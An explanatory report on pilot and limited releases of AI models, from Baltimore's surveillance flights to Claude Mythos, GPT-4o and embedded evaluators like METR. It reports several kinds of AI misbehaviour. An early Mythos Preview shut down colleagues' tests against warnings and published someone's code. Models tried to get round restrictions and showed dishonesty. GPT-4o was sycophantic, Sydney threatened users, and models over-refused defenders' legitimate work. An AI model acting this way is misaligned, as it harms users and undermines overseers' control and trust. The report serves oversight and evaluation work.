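A district judge ruled for the police, and so did two of the three appeal judges who first heard the case. They saw the programme as a way of following people for short periods, since the planes landed every night and each person appeared as a single pixel. In June 2021 the full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, reconsidered the case and ruled the other way by eight votes to seven. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the majority reasoned that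 the police could combine the planes' images with street cameras and number-plate readers to reconstruct where someone had been over many days. It therefore held that looking at the data was a search, and that doing so without a warrant was unconstitutional.

This reasoning would apply equally to a secret programme. A city that had announced the flights more widely or held more public meetings would have lost for the same reason. The close vote shows that the law was uncertain about surveillance, not about disclosure.

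Openness helped the court get its facts right. The Policing Project, which was auditing the flights, told the city's lawyers before the first appeal hearing that they had described the programme inaccurately. The lawyers filed a correction, but it still implied that analysts tracked only people and vehicles linked to a crime scene. The auditors then informed the court themselves, and the majority cited their finding that the company had kept most of the images longer than the city had promised. If the pilot had been secret, the court would have had no public audit to cite, and residents can't sue over flights they don't know about. Announced pilots may therefore lose in court more often than secret ones simply because more of them are challenged.

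The flights had stopped on schedule the October before the ruling. The city had already decided not to renew the programme because of its mixed results, and its new mayor opposed it. But the lawsuit made a third trial very unlikely. In a February 2022 settlement, the police agreed never to resume the programme and to erase its data, with some exceptions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*.

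By then, the police and the company had deleted all but 14.2% of the images. For each case, they kept images taken within a quarter of a mile of the points their analysts had tracked, from 15 minutes before the first point to 15 minutes after the last. That was a sensible way to protect privacy while preserving evidence for trials. But if an analyst had followed the wrong car, the right one might soon have driven out of the area the surviving images covered, and nobody could now find the mistake. The settlement exempted data that the police had already given to RAND and two other evaluators, so it doesn't explain why RAND's final report never appeared.

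### Experiments on admitting and being caught

Real pilots differ in too many ways to show the effect of secrecy alone. Experimenters can hold everything else constant and vary whether people learn about the use of AI, and from whom.

People who admit to using AI lose trust, and they lose more if somebody else exposes it, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Ober does not report how much more. The university's Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less if they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Adding that a human had reviewed the AI's output, as public agencies often do, did not help.

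An operator could take this as an argument for secrecy, since honesty has a price and exposure may never come. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, makes it possible to estimate both sides of that gamble for a government agency. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. They assigned participants at random to one of five groups:

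- Two groups saw a label on each message, which told them that AI had either generated or edited it.
- One group saw no label, and another saw a label denying any use of AI.
- The last group saw no label at first. After the fourth message, they read that news reports had found the CDC using AI for messages like these and choosing not to disclose it.

Everyone then rated the CDC's trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.62 among people who were never told about AI. It was just 0.01 points lower among those who saw a label from the start, but 0.51 points, or about 9%, lower among those who learned from the supposed news reports.

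Long and colleagues also report that disclosure in general reduced trustworthiness by 0.18 points. That figure is misleading, because it combines the two groups who saw labels with the group who read about the concealment. If the groups were about equal in size, the average would be:

(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.51) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.18

So nearly all of the apparent cost of disclosure came from people who learned that the CDC had hidden something.

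An agency that cared only about trust could use these figures to decide whether to hide its use of AI. Hiding it costs more on average if:

chance of exposure × 0.51 > cost of disclosing

If disclosure lowers trust by the estimated 0.01 points, the agency should disclose when the chance of exposure is above about 2%. But the data also fit a drop of up to about 0.17 points, and the agency should then disclose only if the chance of exposure is at least a third. If disclosure lowers trust as much as Schilke and Reimann found, the threshold could be higher still.

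In the CDC experiment, disclosure also made the messages themselves slightly less credible, by 0.18 points, and people learned less from them. Long and colleagues write that people who saw a label knew 17% less, but this overstates the result. Their model estimates the odds of answering a question correctly, which fell by 17%. For someone who would otherwise get 79% of the questions right, the average in the study, that would lower the score to about 76%.

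The contrast with Schilke and Reimann may come from what people thought AI was replacing. A professor who uses AI for grading may seem to be avoiding work that students are paying for, whereas few people care who designs a poster about strep throat. How an organisation discloses AI may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, a study of news readers, found that only some disclosures reduced trust, and that about two thirds of participants preferred a detailed one.

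None of these experiments involved a system that scored or watched the participants. The CDC's messages were harmless, and humans had actually made them. A claimant who discovers that secret software delayed a payment would probably react more strongly than someone who reads that an agency used AI for a social media post. But the participants rated the CDC within minutes of learning about the concealment, and their annoyance may have faded a week later.

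The CDC experiment also can't separate the effect of late disclosure from the effect of the agency being caught. The last group learned about the AI after the event, from journalists, and learned that the agency had hidden it on purpose. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group that heard about the AI equally late but from the agency itself. That comparison matters to an operator who is already running a secret pilot and deciding whether to disclose it. Researchers could measure people's behavior as well as what they say, for instance by asking benefit claimants to share their payslips for a later study and counting how many in each group agree.

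## Limited release of frontier AI models: who gets access and what that shows

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, also try out new systems on a small scale. Unlike Baltimore's police in 2016, they have announced their best-known trials from the start. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly explained that it was giving a new model only to selected organisations, and why.

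Even when such a trial is open, its evidence is incomplete because the developer still chooses who takes part. A toolmaker who invents a device that opens almost any lock might lend it first to 50 locksmiths, so they can replace weak locks before burglars get something similar. If no locksmith has burgled a house after a year, the toolmaker may have protected many homes but has learned almost nothing about what would happen if the device went on sale.

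In a limited release, the developer gives a model to selected users and withholds it from the public. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and makes a decision at each one. Both can limit harm while other people prepare their defences, and both can help the developer learn how the model behaves. A release that limits harm well can still be a poor way to learn about the model.

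### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news or impersonate others in emails. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says the delay gave the public time to become more suspicious of what they read and let OpenAI use findings from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones. OpenAI also arranged for four research institutions to study questions such as how extremists might misuse the model and how readily people believed its text.

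By the end, the researchers had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". They monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, and saw some people discuss misusing GPT-2, but none who seemed able to do much with it. They acknowledged that skilled criminals and governments were much harder to observe, which means the monitoring was weakest for the groups most able to do harm.

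The delay could not have protected anyone for long, because students at two universities reproduced GPT-2 and one group published a similar model. OpenAI's choice of partners also mattered. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, which would widen the range of uses tested. Testers would also have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

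### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. That ability could help defenders repair a hospital's computers or help attackers break into them, so Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would have to pay. It promised a public report within 90 days.

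The programme is a pilot as well as a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, explains that findings from the programme would inform the release of later models.

Access then widened quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Selected users | The public |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview | No access |
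| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | No access |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | No access |
| 9 June | Partners get Mythos 5 | Everyone gets Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic suspends Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access | Fable models remain available |
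| November | Vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2 | Everyone gets Fable 5.2, again the same underlying model |

The first partners were mostly technology companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the June group added industries such as power, water and healthcare, and that every new member had to meet the company's security requirements. The new industries made the group more varied, but every member still had a strong interest in defending computers.

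OpenAI runs a comparable programme. In May it began a limited preview of a security model, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In August it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had found frontier models refusing their legitimate requests.

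Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme must prove their identity, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and make legal declarations, according to The Next Web. At the time, OpenAI was holding back a more capable model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached "Critical", a level above the "High" rating it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI was therefore using limited release for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it considered manageable, and delaying the model that worried it more. It has since built a successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in a comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

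### What the partners found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious.

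Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and that 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. If the rest are similar, about 3,870 of the 6,202 are serious:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the 1,752 at random, so the estimate could be off in either direction. But the labels are much better than those in most welfare pilots, because an expert can reproduce a software flaw and see what it does, and no similar test exists for whether a claimant meant to deceive. The checks still can't show how many flaws the model missed.

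These results are strong evidence that the model is useful to defenders. OpenAI's programme has produced similar evidence, including the discovery of more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system (The Hacker News, 2026). Neither set of findings shows how a model would respond to a lonely teenager or to a criminal who keeps trying to misuse it.

Anthropic's update also shows that the first purpose, preparing defences, was far from complete. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed only 75 of them. Flaws had become easy to find, but repairs still depended on people, many of them volunteers. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

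### The public got a different model

Eighteen days after that update, Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for risky requests. If a request seems to concern hacking or dangerous biology, for example, a less capable model answers it. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Before Fable 5 was released to the public, Glasswing's partners had spent two months with Mythos Preview, an earlier model without the safeguards that Anthropic built for Fable. They received Mythos 5 on the same day that everyone else received Fable 5. Some customers tried Fable 5 early, but the Glasswing results come from Mythos Preview. Pathologists who run silent tests keep the software unchanged to avoid this mismatch between the version tested and the version released.

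Glasswing was therefore a staged release of a level of ability more than of any one product. A partner that used Mythos Preview to repair its software is safer from every later model, whoever builds it. Evidence about how Mythos Preview behaves is harder to apply to later models, which may lack its faults and have new ones.

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it judged its own safeguards ready. It had been testing them for weeks, so the earlier statement may simply have been cautious, but a reader who relied on it would have expected a longer wait.

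### Why a day of testing missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic's own staff were the most informative early users of Mythos Preview. The company tested the model for 24 hours before letting them use it as an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. The testers found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and the company went ahead.

Staff then encountered a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. When one researcher asked it to stop a single test on a shared server, it shut down everyone's similar tests despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it posted a colleague's code on a public web page against that person's wishes.

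Anthropic acknowledged that its 24-hour test had caught none of the most worrying behaviour. The failures were rare, so finding them required far more sessions than the testers could run in a day. As in every limited release, keeping the group of testers small for safety also limited what Anthropic could learn, because the testers tried a narrower range of things.

Outside partners in a small pilot, by contrast, reported no serious incidents, but this isn't good evidence that the model behaved better for them. Anthropic's staff used it heavily, and software scanned records of their sessions for bad behaviour, while the partners' result depends on what they noticed and chose to report. Their agreements may also limit what they tell the public.

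### What no failures in 500,000 uses can prove

Suppose a developer did have perfect records from its partners, and they contained no serious failure in n uses. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the partners might have been lucky. If each use has the same chance p of a serious failure, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A common convention is to ask how large p could be before a clean record would be surprising, with "surprising" meaning a chance of less than 5%. That limit is the value of p for which:

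(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 500,000 uses without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/500,000, or 6 per million. That limit would allow up to 6,000 serious failures in a billion uses. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so two uses each would add up to a billion in a week.

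The same formula shows how many uses a developer needs in order to have a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure at least once, which is about 3/p. Anthropic's monitoring software found that early versions of Mythos Preview, and to a lesser extent the final one, tried to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of their responses. It found clearly dishonest behaviour by early versions in less than 0.0002%. If the true rates were equal to those ceilings, a tester would need:

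| Behaviour | Assumed rate | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |

Anthropic's main automated test of behaviour consists of 2,300 sessions in which another AI model sets traps for the model being tested. A clean result from 2,300 ordinary sessions would rule out only failure rates above about 0.13%. A session with traps may reveal as much as hundreds of ordinary ones, but the traps can reveal only the kinds of failure their designer thought of.

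The limit of 6 per million is also too optimistic if the uses are not independent. Suppose the 500,000 uses come from 50 organisations, and the model fails only when the computer system around it is set up in a particular way. Each organisation's 10,000 uses then test only one set-up. The developer has 50 observations, and the upper limit is about 3/50, so as many as 6% of organisations could have a set-up that causes failures.

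Missed failures further raise the upper limit on the rate of serious failures. If partners notice and report only one serious failure in five, 500,000 uses with no reported failures provide no more evidence than 100,000 fully checked uses with none, and the limit rises from 6 to 30 per million.

### Selected users and everyone else

Better records and more partners would fix those problems but not the locksmith problem, because the formula assumes that uses in the trial resemble those after release.

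Suppose that the public will use a model a billion times, and that one use in 1,000 comes from someone trying to cause serious harm. If 2% of those million attempts succeed, there will be 20,000 serious failures. None of the vetted partners is malicious, so the developer sees no failures in their 500,000 uses and calculates an upper limit of 6,000 for public use, less than a third of the true number.

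Collecting more of the same evidence would make the calculated limit less accurate. After 5 million clean uses by partners, it would fall to 600, while the true figure would still be 20,000. The trial includes no uses by malicious users, so the developer can't put any limit on their success rate.

Even if the developer had picked vetted partners at random, the terms of access would make their behaviour unusual. Partners have given their names, signed agreements and accepted monitoring, and the whole organisation could lose access if one employee misused the model. These conditions discourage misuse, a form of reactivity that the developer wants. They make a limited release safer, but also less informative about how people would use the model without such terms.

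Developers can fill part of the gap by paying people to attack their safeguards. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat its classifiers, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal bypass. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access, apparently because of a reported way round the safeguards. Anthropic disputed its seriousness in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions.

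Partners and the public differ mostly in ways unrelated to malice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the new model responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. A bank's security team using the model to scan code might never have such a conversation. Anthropic found the problem through tests written for the purpose, and says it largely dealt with it by changing the standing instructions the model receives in its public chat service. So a developer can learn some things about public use without involving the public, as long as it knows what to look for.

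Partners also can't show how often the safeguards interfere with harmless requests, because Anthropic lifts the relevant ones for them. A biology student whose homework question goes to a weaker model has been wrongly flagged, much like an honest claimant flagged by a fraud model. Anthropic admitted that it had made Fable's classifiers stricter than it would have liked, and it needed public use to learn where to relax them.

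### The GPT-4o update that testers liked

A developer can also miss a serious fault even after testing a model on ordinary members of the public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

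Before the release, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it. The results of the company's standard behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new version, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the figures more weight than these testers' impressions and released the new version.

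The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

The small test probably didn't fail for lack of users. Sycophancy that becomes obvious within two days can't be very rare. If a fifth of the new version's answers were too flattering, a reviewer who read 30 answers chosen at random would have only about one chance in 800 of seeing none:

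0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.0012

OpenAI had measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. It had also trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result, so good ratings were weak evidence that the answers had improved. DWP hides its model's score from employees to stop the model from influencing its own label. OpenAI had no equivalent protection against a model that had learned to produce answers its raters liked.

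In a better test, reviewers would have compared answers from both versions without knowing which was which, and looked specifically for flattery. The expert testers came closest to this. OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to them, and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the figures look good.

It also promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time, and to let some users volunteer for early versions. Volunteers know they are trying something new, so they can say what bothers them. But they may be more enthusiastic about AI than other people, so OpenAI would still need its random comparison.

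### Which questions a limited release can answer

A limited release is most informative about the work its members actually do:

| Question | How well a limited release to vetted partners answers it |
|---|---|
| Can the model do the partners' work, and how often is it right? | Well, if independent experts check the results |
| Does it often fail at that work? | Well, if partners keep records and report failures |
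| Does it have dangerous but very rare faults? | Poorly, because it may take millions of uses to see one |
| Will it behave in the same way with the public's safeguards switched on? | Poorly, because partners use a different set-up |
| How will it treat children, or people in distress? | Not at all, if partners use it only for security work |
| How often will malicious users succeed? | Not at all, because vetting is meant to keep them out |
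| What will change once everybody has it? | Not at all, because few people do |

A developer could move some of these questions up the table by choosing different partners. For example, a charity that runs a helpline could test conversations with people in distress under supervision. The questions about malicious users and universal access would stay where they are.

### Wide release is not a neutral experiment either

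Releasing a model to everyone would give its developer more data on how it behaves, but the people harmed would have had no more say in the release than the benefit claimants whom Robodebt pursued. Some of the harm would also be permanent. Although OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, it could not undo a decision that someone had made on the new version's advice.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it was released. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the same way for a while before publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The company could then no longer decide to keep the weights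 private, whatever it had learned from the first stage.

Wide release can also be uninformative. It leaves no comparison group, and the most capable attackers try not to attract attention, as OpenAI's researchers recognised when they looked for misuse of GPT-2. A developer might see cyberattacks increase after a release and be unable to tell whether its own model, a rival's or something else caused the increase.

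Delaying wider access is also risky. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need access to the best defensive tools. If only 200 of them have access when attackers get similar models, the limited release will have protected those organisations and the people who rely on their software, but left many others exposed.

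A staged release offers a compromise, and the 3/n rule can help to set its pace. After n uses without a serious failure, the upper limit on the rate is 3/n. If the developer allows n more uses, doubling the total, it should expect at most about three serious failures:

n × 3/n = 3

If the developer allows 10n more, it should expect at most about 30. Going from 500,000 uses to a billion would take 11 doublings but only four of the larger steps. At a month per step, a cautious developer that only doubles use each time would need almost a year, and its rivals might have released something similar by then.

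The calculation works only if each new group of users resembles the public, including its malicious members, and the developer notices failures when they happen. It also depends on how much harm a failure does. Thirty deleted files may be acceptable if they reveal a fault, but even three successful attacks on hospitals would not be. For harm on that scale, the developer needs tested safeguards and good evidence from hired attackers before it gives the public any access.

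## What early testers may publish and who checks the developer

The hired attackers, partner companies and researchers who test a model before its release usually sign a contract first, and the contract can limit what they make public. Suppose a restaurant invites 20 critics to a preview dinner on condition that it can approve their reviews. Twelve like the food and eight don't. If the restaurant approves all twelve good reviews and two of the bad ones, 12 of the 14 published reviews (86%) will be favourable, although only 60% of the critics liked the food.

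A developer misleads people when it tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. If it also controls what early testers publish, it can mislead people by letting testers publish only their most favorable results.

### What each contract term tends to hide

Non-disclosure agreements forbid testers from revealing what they saw, and sometimes that they took part at all. Findings that nobody asked for are the most likely to be lost. A tester assigned to measure a model's hacking ability will write a report on hacking, which the developer may well publish. If the model also insults the tester, that observation won't fit in the report. When testers can't talk to each other, five people may each see the same fault once and dismiss it as a fluke.

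When the developer must approve publications in advance, embarrassing examples are the most likely to be lost. Redactions, by contrast, usually remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion itself. Some are trivial, such as those in the 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Lucas Sato of METR later listed them: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. None of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

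Short testing periods make it harder to find faults that are rare or slow to appear. If a model fails in one session in 500, a tester who runs 200 sessions a week has about a 33% chance of seeing a failure in one week and a 91% chance in six weeks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

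Testers depend on the developer for access to the next model. A tester who wants another invitation may choose the more favourable reading of ambiguous evidence, which can remove findings before the developer sees them. Testers are probably more likely to hold back criticism of the company's conduct than criticism of the model. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 in 2022, has said that he took his worries about OpenAI's safety testing to a member of its board, and that the company then dropped him from the programme for discussing the model with others.

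Testers who depend on a developer sometimes still criticise it publicly. METR (2026) published an unfavourable review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, followed by an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. But METR is well known, so dropping it would attract attention, whereas a freelance tester has less protection.

### An early complaint about Sydney

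A warning can also go unused even when no contract keeps it secret. In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot in Bing, the company's search engine, had become rude. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. Microsoft later told The Verge that it had been testing earlier versions of the chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India since late 2020.

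Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, about eleven weeks after the complaint. Within days it was insulting and threatening some users, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, saying that long ones could confuse the model. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but Microsoft had also been testing the chatbot on ordinary users outside the lab.

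The forum post is weak evidence about the model that Microsoft launched. The user may have been talking to an older version, and a few complaints can't show how often a fault occurs. The complaints were still a good reason to read a few hundred long conversations from the trial before the launch.

The safety board that was supposed to check the model may have known even less than the forum's readers. Microsoft and OpenAI shared this board, which had to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early form of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and that the board found out from reports of Bing behaving strangely. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that small tests had included answers from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

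### The artists who leaked Sora

In 2024 OpenAI gave several hundred artists early access to Sora, a model that makes videos. On 26 November some of them put a tool online that let anybody use Sora, and OpenAI suspended early access about three hours later. In an open letter, they complained that artists were testing the product without pay and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They called the programme "less about creative expression and critique, and more about PR and advertisement".

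OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback. It said the artists' only obligations were to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves. Both sides could be right, because an artist may be free to leave but unable to publish a bad clip.

OpenAI could see every clip, so approval would have made little difference to what it knew about Sora's faults. Shy Kids, the Toronto group behind one of the first Sora films, told the trade site fxguide that they had generated roughly 300 times as much footage as they used. But the public could not have learned this from the film alone. The interview suggests that OpenAI did not suppress everything unflattering, but viewers needed the failure rate alongside the film, not in a trade publication.

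### Moving the evaluators inside

Artists and hired attackers see what a model does but not how the developer trained it or how its staff use it. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently outsiders often tested a finished model shortly before its public release. Some of the worst failures can happen earlier, while the company uses the model internally. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved while Anthropic's staff were using them.

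An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer, under agreed terms on what it may publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks. According to Dmytro Syzov (2026), who quotes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and the design of its models. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

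OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Their terms vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
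| What the developer can ask to remove | Information in narrow categories | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. If it finds that a released model rarely deceives people and an internal one often does, the public will hear only the first result. An unredacted version of the results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the staff being assessed will see both.

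Transluce has also promised to list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. That is more than most evaluators of public pilots disclose. In Baltimore, for instance, only an audit and a correction to the appeal court established what the analysts had been doing.

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a rule quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule stops one employee's mistake from becoming a published finding. It can also keep evidence that exists only in people's memories unpublished, such as whether a manager pressed a team to finish a safety test early. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers would then know that information was missing, which makes the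 missing information a shallow secret in Pozen's sense. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics cited in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce agrees with the critics on the facts and says its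 own access is not comparable to an employee's.

None of this gives evaluators the power of a regulator. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of examiners placed by regulators inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

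Money is a smaller worry in these cases, since METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but it may become a bigger one. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake in a client's goodwill has more to lose from a harsh report than METR does.

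### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. They show what deep access can achieve and how much of it can stay hidden. The speed-up matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice problems between one model and the next.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which was less confident and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of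 1.97.

Anthropic's public sentence was literally true of that indicator, which was 1.5% below the limit, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but adds that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have discovered the difference, so this finding is a success for embedded evaluation.

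Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed, so it did not concede METR's point about July. Anthropic's forecasts might have led it to the same conclusion without METR, so the timing alone doesn't show that METR prompted the statement.

The second report is harder for outsiders to use. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three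 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

A reader can test how much the published evidence supports by itself. It consists largely of scores on an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
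| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A figure of 1.1 would mean that progress had barely accelerated. The public scores therefore suggest a large speed-up but don't establish one. Beyond those scores, readers must trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged they have to do so "much more than would be ideal".

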